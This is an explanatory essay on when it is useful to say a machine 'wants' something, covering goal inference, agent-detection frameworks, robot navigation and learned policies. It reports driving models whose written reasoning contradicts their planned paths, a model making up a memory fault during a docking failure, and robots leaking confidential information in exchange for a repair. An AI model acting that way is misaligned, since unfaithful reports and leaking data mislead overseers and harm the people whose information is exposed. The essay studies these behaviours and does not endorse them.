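The left-hand side is the probability of a goal given what the observer has seen, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A goal gets a high probability if someone who had it would probably have behaved this way and if it was plausible to begin with.

To fill in the middle term, one needs to know how somebody with a given goal would act. Baker and colleagues give each step a cost that depends on its length, and the costs stop when the agent reaches its goal. The value of an action is minus the total cost that the agent can expect if it takes that action, and better actions are likelier:

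P(action | goal) ∝ exp(*β* × value)

The number *β* measures how consistently the agent picks good actions. If *β* is 2, an action with a cost one unit higher than the best action's is about one-seventh as likely. If *β* is 0, the agent moves at random.

Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, people gave lower ratings to the goal that the gap led to. The same path round a solid wall didn't lower their ratings for that goal, since there was no short cut to ignore. A version of the model in which the goal could occasionally change had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings. But a crude rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. Most of the paths were too simple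 to distinguish the model from the rule, and their predictions differed mainly when the latest steps were ambiguous and the earlier ones were not.

This is good evidence about how people infer goals, but it doesn't show that the things they watch have any. The researchers told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, and built the same assumption into the model. The model compares one goal with another and doesn't allow for the possibility that there is no goal. Given a falling stone and three places where it might land, the model would still divide the probability among three goals.

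The model also assumes that the agent knows everything about its surroundings. If the cart rolled into a glass door, an observer using this model would have to conclude that the cart chose its actions very badly or was heading for the door on purpose. She couldn't conclude that it had failed to detect the door. Baker and colleagues sketch a broader model in which an agent's beliefs can be wrong, and mention work on inferring whether a moving thing is an intentional agent, but their experiments test neither.

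### Goal-seekers and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supply the missing answer. They describe an agent by what it is trying to achieve, and a device by the output it gives for each input. Each kind of description starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then favours the kind that made the observed behaviour more probable. (They leave out the design stance.)

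The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons and usually takes an optimal step toward it. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rule tables. The device description spreads its probability over all of them, so it does well only when the triangle keeps making the same move in the same situation.

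Each description's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's path. Lower scores are better, and a difference of one point means a factor of about 2.7 in probability. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description scored 11.31 and the device description 18.16. The agent description also scored better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because that balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description scored much better.

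In another test, the triangle turned whenever it faced a wall. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls", which is much like the bystander's sentence about the cart. The device description scored 20.09 and the agent description 45.55, a result that strongly favours the device description. (The paper puts the final odds at about thirty million to one, which is lower than these scores imply.) But the only goals that Orseau and colleagues allowed the triangle were the four balloons. The result therefore shows that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, and leaves open how well "it wants to avoid walls" would have done. A fair test of the bystander's sentence would have to include the goal she ascribed.

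The verdicts also apply only to the triangle's path, not to the mechanism that moves it. In these tests the experimenter could dictate every move the triangle made, so the same person steering the same triangle could produce an "agent" with one path and a "device" with another.

These models can classify a machine as an agent even if it only reacts. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" between the two descriptions, since "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation called FIT-Eval,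 which gives its lowest grade for purpose to systems that have no goal representation and behave purely reactively. The cart clearly belongs in that grade, but the example of AlphaGo's network shows why the grade shouldn't be used to decide whether talk of goals helps with prediction.

A machine might also have a goal and pursue it badly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) allows for this by measuring how well one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal at some level of competence, using whichever level predicts best. One could use this method to score "it avoids collisions" as a description of a clumsy robot without assuming that the robot is good at avoiding them.

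### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly. Its behaviour is the best possible for the goal of stopping the water, though nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue that Orseau and colleagues' method can wrongly classify an object as an agent when it fits a goal only by luck. They also point out that a goal-based description is no shorter than a mechanical one when the system has only a few possible behaviours, because the mechanical description is already about as short as it can be. The cart, which either brakes or doesn't, is close to this case.

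Another proposal is that something is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do given what one has observed. A firm counts as an agent by this test because it will probably change its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

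The simplest example is a mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will start going left. The mouse will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

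The same method can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice. This shows that being on the right-hand side was only a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a thermostat by imagining the heater altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so by their test it isn't an agent. The equivalent for the cart is to rewire it so that the braking signal speeds up the motor. When the scanner reads less than 0.8 metres, the cart still sends that signal and accelerates into the box. It will keep doing this however many boxes it hits. The wet floor was a milder version of this test, because the water changed the effect of braking but the cart still braked at the same distance.

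But if the designers of the thermostat had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. The cart and its design process also count as an agent, because an engineer who knows that the floor will be wet sets the braking distance to 1.3 metres instead of 0.8.

One can then ask what the engineer wanted, as with the mouse. If locked gates kept everything out of the corridor, braking would no longer affect collisions. If the engineer would then stop caring whether the floor is wet, the short stops were a means of preventing collisions. If the engineer would still insist on 1.3 metres, the engineer had some other reason for wanting them.

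Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This suggests reading the bystander's sentence charitably, as meaning that somebody didn't want the cart to hit the box. But that reading is a poor guide to how the cart will behave, because the engineer is no longer there and nobody will redo the calculation if a pipe bursts.

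The test is less decisive for a cart that learns. If new software measures how far the cart slid at each stop and raises the braking distance from 0.8 to 1.3 metres after a wet stop, the cart seems to adapt its policy. But an engineer could also describe the software by a single rule that never changes, "brake at the distance that the last stop required". Whether the cart has adapted depends on whether one treats the last slide as something the cart observes or as something that changes its policy. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes, and that the level of detail may affect whether one finds an agent.

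*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) considers only a system's outward behaviour and argues that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. It questions whether checking that a system's behaviour is optimal for some task can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that the existing measures show only how well a formal model fits a system.

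If this is right, no instrument could detect whether the cart is an agent. But the bystander can still state a particular goal and a particular mechanism, and see which does better on a set of trials. Anyone who accepts her two statements and starting odds will get the same result.

### Eight trials with the cart

Let hypothesis A be that the cart avoids contact by any means, and hypothesis D that it brakes when the scanner reads under 0.8 metres. Each assigns a probability of 0.9 to what it predicts and 0.1 to anything else, to allow for a sticky brake or a careless observer. The two hypotheses are equally probable at the start.

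The cart first makes five ordinary stops for boxes. Each stop has a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses, so the series has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, under both, and the odds remain 1 to 1. They would still be 1 to 1 after a hundred more such stops. Somebody who has worked beside the cart for years can therefore be quite sure that it avoids collisions without having any evidence for A over D.

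The next three trials are less ordinary. In the first, the cart approaches a glass door, which most of the laser light passes through. In the second, it meets a cloud of steam. In the third, it is parked, and a trolley rolls at it from behind, where it has no scanner.

| Trial | Scanner | A predicts | D predicts | What the cart does | Odds for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five boxes | Under 0.8 m | Stops | Stops | Stops | 1 to 1 |
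| Glass door | Nothing near | Stops | Rolls on | Rolls on | 9 to 1 |
| Steam | Under 0.8 m | Rolls on | Stops | Stops | 81 to 1 |
| Trolley from behind | Nothing near | Moves away | Stays put | Stays put | 729 to 1 |

The outcome of each of the last three trials had a probability of 0.9 under D and 0.1 under A, so each trial multiplies the odds in favour of D by nine, and together they multiply them by 9³ = 729. The probability of D is now 729/730, or about 99.9 per cent.

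The exact number is not very informative, because it depends on the 0.9. If each hypothesis had given a probability of only 0.6 to its own predictions and 0.4 to the alternative, the same three trials would have produced odds of about 3.4 to 1. The calculation also treats the trials as independent and tests only one rather demanding version of the goal, which requires the cart to avoid a collision "by any means." Still, that is roughly what people expect of a person who doesn't want to hit something, and A fails because its prediction is wrong in all three trials.

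### When a false belief can save the goal

A defender of A can reply that the cart did want to avoid the glass door but believed the way was clear. With this belief added, A also predicts that the cart will roll on. Both hypotheses now give the collision a probability of 0.9, so it no longer favors either one, and the odds fall from 729:1 to 81:1.

People constantly explain one another's mistakes by assuming a false belief, and they are usually right to. Someone who walks into a glass door didn't want to hit it and presumably thought the way was clear. But *Grokking the Intentional Stance* notes that Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs doesn't capture false ones. The person explaining the behavior has to add them separately, and without some restriction could add one wherever a prediction had failed.

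Probability theory provides part of the restriction. The figure of 81 to 1 holds only if A predicted the false belief with certainty. Suppose instead that, before the trial, the cart had only a one in ten chance of wrongly taking the way to be clear. Then A gave the collision a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, D still gave it 0.9, and the odds against A after all three trials are 405 to 1. The rescue reduces the odds against A by the full factor of nine only if the defender had good reason to expect the mistake.

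Baker and colleagues discuss the same danger with goals. Any path can be explained perfectly by adding enough subgoals, so that every small detour on somebody's way home becomes an errand. Their model therefore gives complicated goals a lower initial probability, so inferring one takes stronger evidence. The best evidence for a real errand is that the person passes through the same spot from several different starting points, especially when it is well out of the way. Twenty-three people who watched dots make such detours judged in much the same way, and the model with subgoals had a correlation of 0.96 with their predictions of where a dot would go next. The correlation was only 0.54 for models that explained the detours as changes of goal, because if a dot can change its goal for no reason, its next move is hard to predict.

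Saying "it changed its mind" would therefore be an even easier way to defend A than attributing a false belief. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) partly restricts this defense by defining commitment to a goal in terms of an "intention quotient". The quotient must stay high from some point on, and may drop sharply only when the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is no longer feasible.

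Attributing a false belief about the glass to the cart is fair, because evidence other than the collision supports it. The scanner's log contains no reading under 0.8 metres, and anyone who knows about lasers and glass could have predicted the mistake. We can also use the belief to predict that the cart will roll at every clean glass door, but stop if somebody tapes a large poster to the glass at the height of the scanner. If it ignores the poster, the explanation is wrong.

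An empty rescue has neither of these features. Suppose the cart hits a cardboard box while the log shows the distance falling steadily to zero. One could still say that the cart believed the way was clear, but the only evidence for that belief would be the collision it is supposed to explain. Attributing the belief also would not help predict what the cart will do at the next box.

By this standard, A's other two failures should also be excused. The cart stopped for steam because it believed something was there, and it ignored the trolley because it didn't know one was coming. The log supports both claims. If A had predicted both mistakes with certainty, like the one about the glass, the odds would be back to 1 to 1. However, the defender is now using the scanner to determine what the cart believes, which is D's account of what the cart detects.

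The remaining part of A is the claim that the cart will use any means to avoid what it has detected. None of the eight trials tested this claim, which is also the one relevant to Bennett's unity condition. Suppose the cart is parked again and the trolley rolls slowly toward it from the front. The logged distance shrinks from three metres to zero while the cart stays where it is, and the odds go back up to 9 to 1 for D. Because the log shows that the cart detected the trolley, a defender of A can't say this time that the cart didn't know it was there. The defender could say that the cart believed the trolley would stop, but nothing in the log suggests such a belief, and nobody would have proposed it if the cart had moved.

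## What is inside robots that avoid collisions

An engineer who can open the cart can tell what it will do about a trolley without rolling one at it, because the wiring connects a short distance reading to the brakes and to nothing else. But many robots that avoid collisions work differently. Some plan a route on a map where squares near an obstacle carry a penalty. Others learned to steer in a simulator that took points off for every crash, and some of the newest write out their reasoning in English before they move. A bystander could say "it didn't want to hit the box" about any of them, but how wrong she would be depends on the robot.

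### An echo and a threshold

Engineers call the cart's reaction a protective stop. When a sensor detects something within a set distance, the cart halts, whatever else it was doing. The closest thing to a want inside the cart is a comparison between the latest distance and the number 0.8. No part of the cart represents a collision. The description "it brakes when something gets close" is almost true, and glass is the main exception.

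The scanner times the echo of an infrared pulse, so it detects only things that send light back to it, and clear glass sends back very little. When light hits a surface head-on, the share that reflects (*R*) depends on the material's refractive index (*n*), which measures how much the material slows light down:

*R* = ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))²

For window glass, *n* is about 1.5, so *R* is (0.5/2.5)², or 0.04. A pane has two faces, so it reflects about 8 per cent of the light and lets about 92 per cent through, ignoring the little that the glass absorbs. If there is a wall behind the door, four metres from the scanner, the light hits it and crosses the pane again on its way back. The wall's echo has 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85 per cent, of the strength it would have with the door open, so the scanner measures a distance of four metres.

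Most of the 8 per cent misses the scanner as well. Cardboard is rough enough to scatter light in all directions, so some of it always comes back. Glass reflects like a mirror, so light returns to the scanner only where the beam hits the pane almost squarely. That patch is half as wide as the scanner's lens, because reflected light lands twice as far off-centre as the point where it hit the glass. A scanner set to detect objects the width of a leg may filter out such a narrow echo, and if the door is ajar, the spot where the beam would hit it squarely may lie beyond its edge. Dirt or frosted film on the glass makes the door detectable because it scatters light as cardboard does.

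The bystander can still explain the collision by a false belief. But if she also thinks the cart doesn't want to hit things, she will expect it to stop pushing once it hits the door, as a person would. Even when the cart is against the pane, its scanner still measures the distance to the wall through the glass. Unless its makers have added another sensor, such as a bumper switch, the cart keeps turning its wheels until somebody switches it off or something breaks. The sentence "It brakes when an echo comes back early" is no longer than hers, and it correctly implies that the cart will keep pushing.

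### A price on passing close

Nav2 is open-source software that steers wheeled robots. It divides the floor into a grid of small squares and gives each square a cost. In the software's list of fixed values, which Marder-Eppstein wrote, a square with an obstacle in it costs 254 and a free square costs 0. A part of the program called the inflation layer then raises the cost of the squares around each obstacle. The formula is in Nav2's *inflation_layer.hpp* (2026):

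cost = 252 × e^(−*k*(*d* − *r*)), rounded down to a whole number

Here *d* is the distance from the square to the nearest obstacle, and *r*, the inscribed radius, is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline. A robot whose centre is within *r* of an obstacle is already touching it, so those squares get a value of 253 regardless of the formula. *k* sets how quickly the value falls with distance. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* gives defaults of 10 for *k* and 0.55 metres for the distance beyond which the layer adds nothing.

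For a robot with an inscribed radius of 0.3 metres, a square 0.4 metres from a box costs 252 × e⁻¹, or 92. At 0.5 metres the cost is 252 × e⁻², or 34. So ten centimetres of extra clearance takes off almost two thirds of the cost. A lower value of *k* makes the cost fall more slowly:

| Distance from the obstacle | Cost with *k* = 10 | Cost with *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 253 | 253 |
| 0.4 m | 92 | 186 |
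| 0.5 m | 34 | 138 |
| 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |

A planning program then looks for the route with the lowest total. Planners differ in how they combine the squares' costs with distance, but suppose one adds 50 points for every ten centimetres of travel, plus the cost of the square. A direct route of one metre that passes 0.4 metres from a box totals 10 × (50 + 92) = 1,420 points. A two-metre detour through free squares totals 20 × 50 = 1,000, so the robot takes the detour. If somebody moves the box ten centimetres further away, the direct route totals 840 and the robot takes it. If the box stays where it was but the detour is three metres long, the detour totals 1,500, so the robot takes the direct route close to the box.

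The costs in the grid are much closer to a want than anything in the cart is. The planner trades nearness against distance, which is part of what "didn't want to" suggests, and it will find a way round an arrangement of chairs that nobody foresaw. Changing the number also changes the behaviour as one would expect of a want. With *k* at 3, the direct route past a box half a metre away has a cost of 1,880 points, and the robot goes the long way round even if that means three metres, as a person might after becoming more worried about collisions. Someone who knows only that this robot "doesn't like getting close to things" can correctly predict much of what it does. "Passing close costs it points" is just as short, though, and leads a listener to ask what sets the number of points.

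This layer calculates cost from distance alone, so a wall and a toddler 0.4 metres away both get a cost of 92. A robot that relies on it leaves the same room for both, whereas a person who didn't want to hit anyone would leave more for the toddler, who might step sideways. Developers can add another layer for people, but then somebody has to decide how high a cost to assign to a toddler. If the map comes from a laser scanner, the scanner may miss a clean glass door, which would then get a cost of zero.

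### A penalty that stays in the training program

Some robots have neither a braking rule nor a map of costs. A neural network turns each camera image directly into steering and speed, and this network is the robot's policy. Engineers can produce one by reinforcement learning. They write a scoring rule, such as one point for every metre travelled and minus ten for every collision, and let the network drive in a simulator, with some randomness in what it does. After each run, the training program adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. In one of the simplest methods, the change in the weights (Δ*w*) for each action is

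Δ*w* = *α* × (score − average score) × ∇ log P(action | image)

The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely when the network gets that image, and *α* sets the size of the step. The actions in a run become more likely if the run scored above average, and usually less likely if it included a crash. If training goes well, crashes become rare after enough runs.

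The minus ten is used only in this formula, where it affects how far the weights move. The network never receives it as an input. After training, the engineers copy the weights to the robot but not the scoring rule, so raising the crash penalty from ten to a thousand at that point has no effect on the robot. With the planner, by contrast, a technician who changes *k* gets different routes the same day. The penalty reflects what the engineers wanted, and it shaped the policy, but the policy may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

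A second reason is that very different policies can earn the same score. Suppose every corridor in the simulator had a grey floor and none of the obstacles was grey. A network that steers towards grey would then crash no more often than one that recognises solid objects and predicts which ones it will hit. Both get the same score, so the formula doesn't favour the second. Now suppose the robot is put in a hospital with green floors and a grey filing cabinet in the corridor. Anyone who thinks that the robot doesn't want to hit things will expect it to go round the cabinet, but the network that steers towards grey will drive into it.

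Training can also produce something closer to a goal. A network might learn to predict where each action leads and reject those that end in a crash. Varied training makes this more likely, because a shortcut such as the one about grey floors stops working when the floors differ. The penalty alone doesn't show which kind of network training has produced. To find out, people have to test the finished robot in conditions that the simulator left out, or look inside it. Until someone does, they can safely say little more than that the robot does what scored well in training.

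*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this sort on driving models. One of the models had trained on a different score, which measured how closely its planned path matched an expert driver's. Expert drivers avoid cyclists, so a model that had learned the experts' aims as well as their paths should avoid cyclists too. The researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, vehicles in the wrong lane and falling cyclists to 66 street scenes from Germany. The model's planned path was an appropriate response in 24.2 per cent of cases.

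None of the models had trained on artificial images, and another AI model judged their responses, so Foutter and colleagues treat the figures as a rough indication rather than a measure of driving ability. In some failures, the model may simply not have recognised a slightly odd-looking cyclist. Even so, the result gives little support for inferring a general aversion to hitting people from a good record on ordinary roads.

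### Reasoning in words before moving

The models in that study also generate text. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements. Some of these models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, first write text describing the scene and what to do about it, a step known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, divides the work between two models. According to *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a language model plans and reasons, and a vision-language-action model turns the plan into movements of joints and grippers.

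With these robots, a bystander can point to English text that looks like a want. If the text says that there is a cyclist ahead and the car should slow down, it is evidence that the car was trying not to hit the cyclist only if the text had something to do with the movement. Foutter and colleagues distinguish between functional reasoning, which improves what the robot does, and faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. A pupil who copies the answer to a sum and then fills in plausible working has written reasoning that isn't faithful.

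In one of the German scenes with an artificial cyclist, the model trained on path error wrote that it should slow down, but its planned path sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without braking. Anyone who had only the text would have predicted both wrongly. Saying "it wrote that it should slow down" instead of "it wanted to slow down" avoids this mistake because it leaves open whether the model slowed down.

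These are single cases, but the same study also tested for the pattern across 200 driving scenes. An annotator compared the text that an Alpamayo model produced for each scene before and after reinforcement learning, and judged whether the text had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The training often made the planned path more accurate even where the text stayed the same or got worse. If the text had determined the path, more accurate paths should usually have come with better text.

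Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model, which they call Pinocchio, to check the text. It makes five checks:

1. Does the description fit the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the chosen manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the path also fit the justification?

The researchers used Pinocchio's verdicts as an extra score in training. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a model trained only on path error passed all five checks 43.4 per cent of the time. A model trained on Pinocchio's verdicts as well passed 61.4 per cent of the time, but its paths were about 4 per cent less accurate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did the marking, and on a sample of 100 texts its marks mostly matched those of the majority of four human annotators.

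Foutter and colleagues point out that text can pass the checks without being faithful. A model could compute its path in one way and write matching text in another, and still pass every check. Training on the verdicts could even encourage this, since it rewards agreement between text and path however it arises. On the artificial hazards, the model with the extra training recognised the hazard and responded to it for the right reason in only 7.6 per cent of cases, against 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5.

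Testing whether a robot's written reasoning drives its movement requires changing the reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing this in simulation partly changed what the robot did. So for at least one model, the text affects the movement but doesn't fully explain it.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) interrupts the reasoning instead. The researchers make the model output a movement before it reasons, then after one step, after two and so on, and compare each movement with the one it makes after finishing its reasoning. If an early movement differs a lot from the final one, the remaining steps mattered. The difference was notably small when the model had written nothing, which suggests that it would have moved in much the same way without reasoning. The researchers attribute this to having adapted the model from an older one that didn't need to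 write anything before acting.

*Do What You Say* (2025) names a related problem, the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap", which is the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements. This mismatch can arise even when the plan drives the movements, because the robot may be too clumsy to carry it out. That fault is as dangerous to someone standing in front of the robot as a plan that doesn't drive the movements, but an engineer would repair the two differently.

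### The robot that couldn't dock

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in everyday settings, had language models control a robot in an office. The company describes the robot as a vacuum with a laser scanner and a camera. At each step, the model received information about the robot's surroundings, wrote some reasoning and chose an action from a list, such as driving forward, turning, taking a photograph or returning to the charging dock. Sharrock and colleagues scored models from 2025 on six delivery tasks. The best model completed 40 per cent of its attempts, while people who steered the same robot through a web page averaged 95 per cent.

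In early runs the robot drove down the stairs because nobody had told the model that it had wheels. Once its instructions mentioned the wheels, it began avoiding stairs. Another time, a model trying to warn the staff about some stairs moved closer to photograph them and drove off the edge. A colleague who read its messages would have thought it knew about the danger and wanted to keep people away, and would have expected it to stay back. It fell because the models often misjudged what their cameras showed and controlled small movements badly, and the colleague couldn't have seen either fault in the warning.

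The best-known episode took place while the company was still developing the test. The robot's battery was running down and the charging dock had stopped working properly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, kept receiving the same instruction to dock. Its first two replies were helpful. They included the battery level of 19 per cent, a report that the docking command had timed out, and a suggestion to check for obstacles and make sure the dock had power.

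After about twenty failures, the replies had become pages of capital letters. One included an announcement of an "existential crisis". Another was written as a therapy session, with a diagnosis of "docking anxiety, separation from charger", and a later one was a musical about a robot that cannot find its dock. The replies also included a quotation from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

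The model wrote jokes about the robot's failure to dock. The company's own post, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, calls this a "complete meltdown" in a "desperate situation". The staff also write that watching the robot was like watching a dog and wondering what was going through its mind. Tom's Hardware's *Stressed-out LLM-powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown* went further and reported that the failures had provoked the model through "what it must have seen as an existential crisis".

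That sentence is safer because the text is poor evidence of distress. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about robots that malfunction and lose their minds, and a long series of identical commands and failures could easily begin such a story. The model also made claims about hardware, which are easier to check. It wrote that its memory had become corrupt and that the whole system had failed, but it went on producing text and reporting the same battery level and voltage. If it made up the memory fault, there is no good reason to treat the anxiety in the same passage as a report.

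Sharrock and colleagues also could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but produced nothing close to the earlier monologues. Someone who had concluded that robots panic when their batteries run low would have wrongly expected similar monologues from the newer models.

The episode gave the company an idea for a further test, which assumed that a low battery puts a model under stress. The staff let the battery run down, made the charger seem broken to the model, and offered to repair it in exchange for confidential information on somebody's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though perhaps without recognising that the contents were confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but told the staff where to find the open laptop. Sharrock and colleagues don't report what the same models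 did with a full battery, so the results show that the models could leak information, but not whether the low battery affected what they did.

### One journey in three vocabularies

Nobody at Andon Labs had asked for a musical. But the makers of a robot can also choose in advance how it will talk about itself. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, describe a platform that does this for a simulated wheeled robot in a bookshop and a small flat. Nav2 does the driving. A language model passes on the user's commands and reports what the robot is doing, in one of three styles. Asked to go to the shelf of books on wellness, it produced these:

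| Style | Sample | Stance it should encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Agentive | "I believe I know where I'm going" | Intentional |
| Teleological | "The goal of this movement is to navigate to the wellness location" | Design |
| Mechanistic | "Publishing Twist: linear.x=-1.56, linear.y=-1.59" | Physical |

Pisaneschi and colleagues intend the robot's behaviour to be the same in all three cases, so that any difference in what people think of the robot must come from the words. The platform is a proposed instrument, and the paper contains sample conversations but no participant data, so we can't yet tell from it which style leads people to better predictions.

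The samples show that a mechanistic style doesn't guarantee truth. A "Twist" command sets a robot's speed in each direction, but −1.56 and −1.59 are the shelf's map coordinates. As written, the command would make the robot reverse at 1.56 metres per second while sliding sideways slightly faster, and this type of robot can't slide sideways. The language model's line is wrong, but it looks like part of an engineer's log, so a listener who distrusts talk of beliefs might well trust it.

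The agentive style goes wrong in a more familiar way when it makes the robot sound like a person. When the user sent the robot to the bed in the flat, it called the bed a "cozy spot where I can rest and recharge", as a tired person might. In another conversation, it said that it was 95 per cent confident of its position, and the program does hold something that matches this. Its "beliefs" are records, each with a content, a source and a confidence between 0 and 1. Its "desires" are records with a priority and an origin, such as a command from the user. Pisaneschi and colleagues say that this is a way of organising information, and that they are not claiming that the robot has mental states. McDermott's complaint about wishful names still applies, but "I'm 95 per cent confident" at least gives the user information about the robot that she could check.

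### Explanations by goals and beliefs

People seem to like it when robots give reasons. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, showed 468 people in the United Kingdom written descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot, each with an explanation. The explanation gave the robot's goal, its belief, or both, or it just restated the action. Participants rated how useful each explanation was for understanding the action, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant saw seven explanations of each type, so the total rating for a type could range from 7 to 49.

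Explanations that gave both a goal and a belief had a median total score of 42. Those that gave only a belief scored 38, those that gave only a goal scored 36, and those that restated the action scored 20. The difference between beliefs and goals was not statistically significant. For 64 per cent of participants, the combination of goal and belief ranked first or tied for first. People who thought the robot was more rational gave higher ratings to all the explanations that included reasons.

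This is decent evidence about which explanations people find satisfying, but little evidence about what they learn from them. Participants didn't have to predict what the robot would do next, and none of them met it. None of the four types of explanation was mechanistic, so those that cited goals and beliefs only had to be more satisfying than one that explained nothing. A fairer test would compare "it wanted to avoid the box and thought it was too close" with "it brakes for anything within 0.8 metres".

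When the robot had cooked a meal, the "belief" that participants read as an explanation was that it was close to a usual mealtime. That describes the time of day without any mental vocabulary. So people may have found the explanations useful partly because they learned what circumstances triggered the robot's action. A screen showing the cart's distance reading would also give them that information, without mentioning what the cart wants.

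Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, argue that robots should explain their intentional actions in terms of beliefs and desires, since people already use these to make sense of one another. One unsolved problem they list is that robots perceive the world differently from people, who may not readily understand a robot's point of view. If the cart said "I thought the way was clear" after hitting the glass door, a listener might not realise that it will hit the same door again.

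Listeners may also assume that a robot has beliefs its explanation doesn't mention. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone tried to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot was looking away. Of these viewers, 19 per cent attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have such beliefs about other minds. The viewers who attributed this belief to the robot were also less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a later negotiation. Telling these viewers only where the robot took the ball to be would not have corrected them, because a robot that suspected a trick could have given the same explanation.

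## Studies of how people describe robot behaviour

The viewers who thought Pepper suspected a trick were watching a machine with cameras and a computer in it, but people also ascribe mental states to things with nothing inside them. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. When asked what had happened, nearly everyone told a story about living beings, usually people, with a chase and a large triangle that bullied the others. The intention behind the chase belonged to Heider and Simmel, who had made the film by moving the shapes slightly between frames.

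The film has no faces, hands or voices, so movement alone can be enough to start people talking about wants and fears. If so, they should talk about the cart in much the same way as about a robot with a head, but some brain research suggests otherwise. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) cites an experiment in which people watched humans, monkeys and dogs move their mouths. The same brain areas responded to all three, but less to the monkeys than to the humans, and least to the dogs. If understanding depends on resemblance to us, people should find a humanoid robot easier to interpret than a robot lawnmower.

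### Two cooks in the same kitchen

To compare a humanoid robot with a person, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke gave 93 university students a questionnaire about a cook called Ellis. Each of its eight pages had one photograph with a one-sentence caption. They discarded three questionnaires. Of the rest, 47 showed Ellis as a woman and 43 as a humanoid robot. On four pages things go well: Ellis mops the floor, makes a fantastic cake, gets a tip from the dinner guests and is happy to be in the kitchen. On the other four, Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner, burns the cake, breaks a glass and is frustrated over cooking.

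The students rated how intentional and desirable each behaviour was, and how much control Ellis had over it, on a scale from 1 to 7. They used the same scale to rate the plausibility of seven kinds of cause, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event and a disposition.

| Average rating | Ellis as a woman | Ellis as a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional (all eight behaviours) | 4.14 | 4.16 |
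| Under Ellis's control (all eight) | 4.61 | 4.08 |
| Desirable (all eight) | 3.82 | 4.17 |
| A conscious goal caused the burnt cake | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| A conscious goal caused the broken glass | 1.6 | 2.5 |

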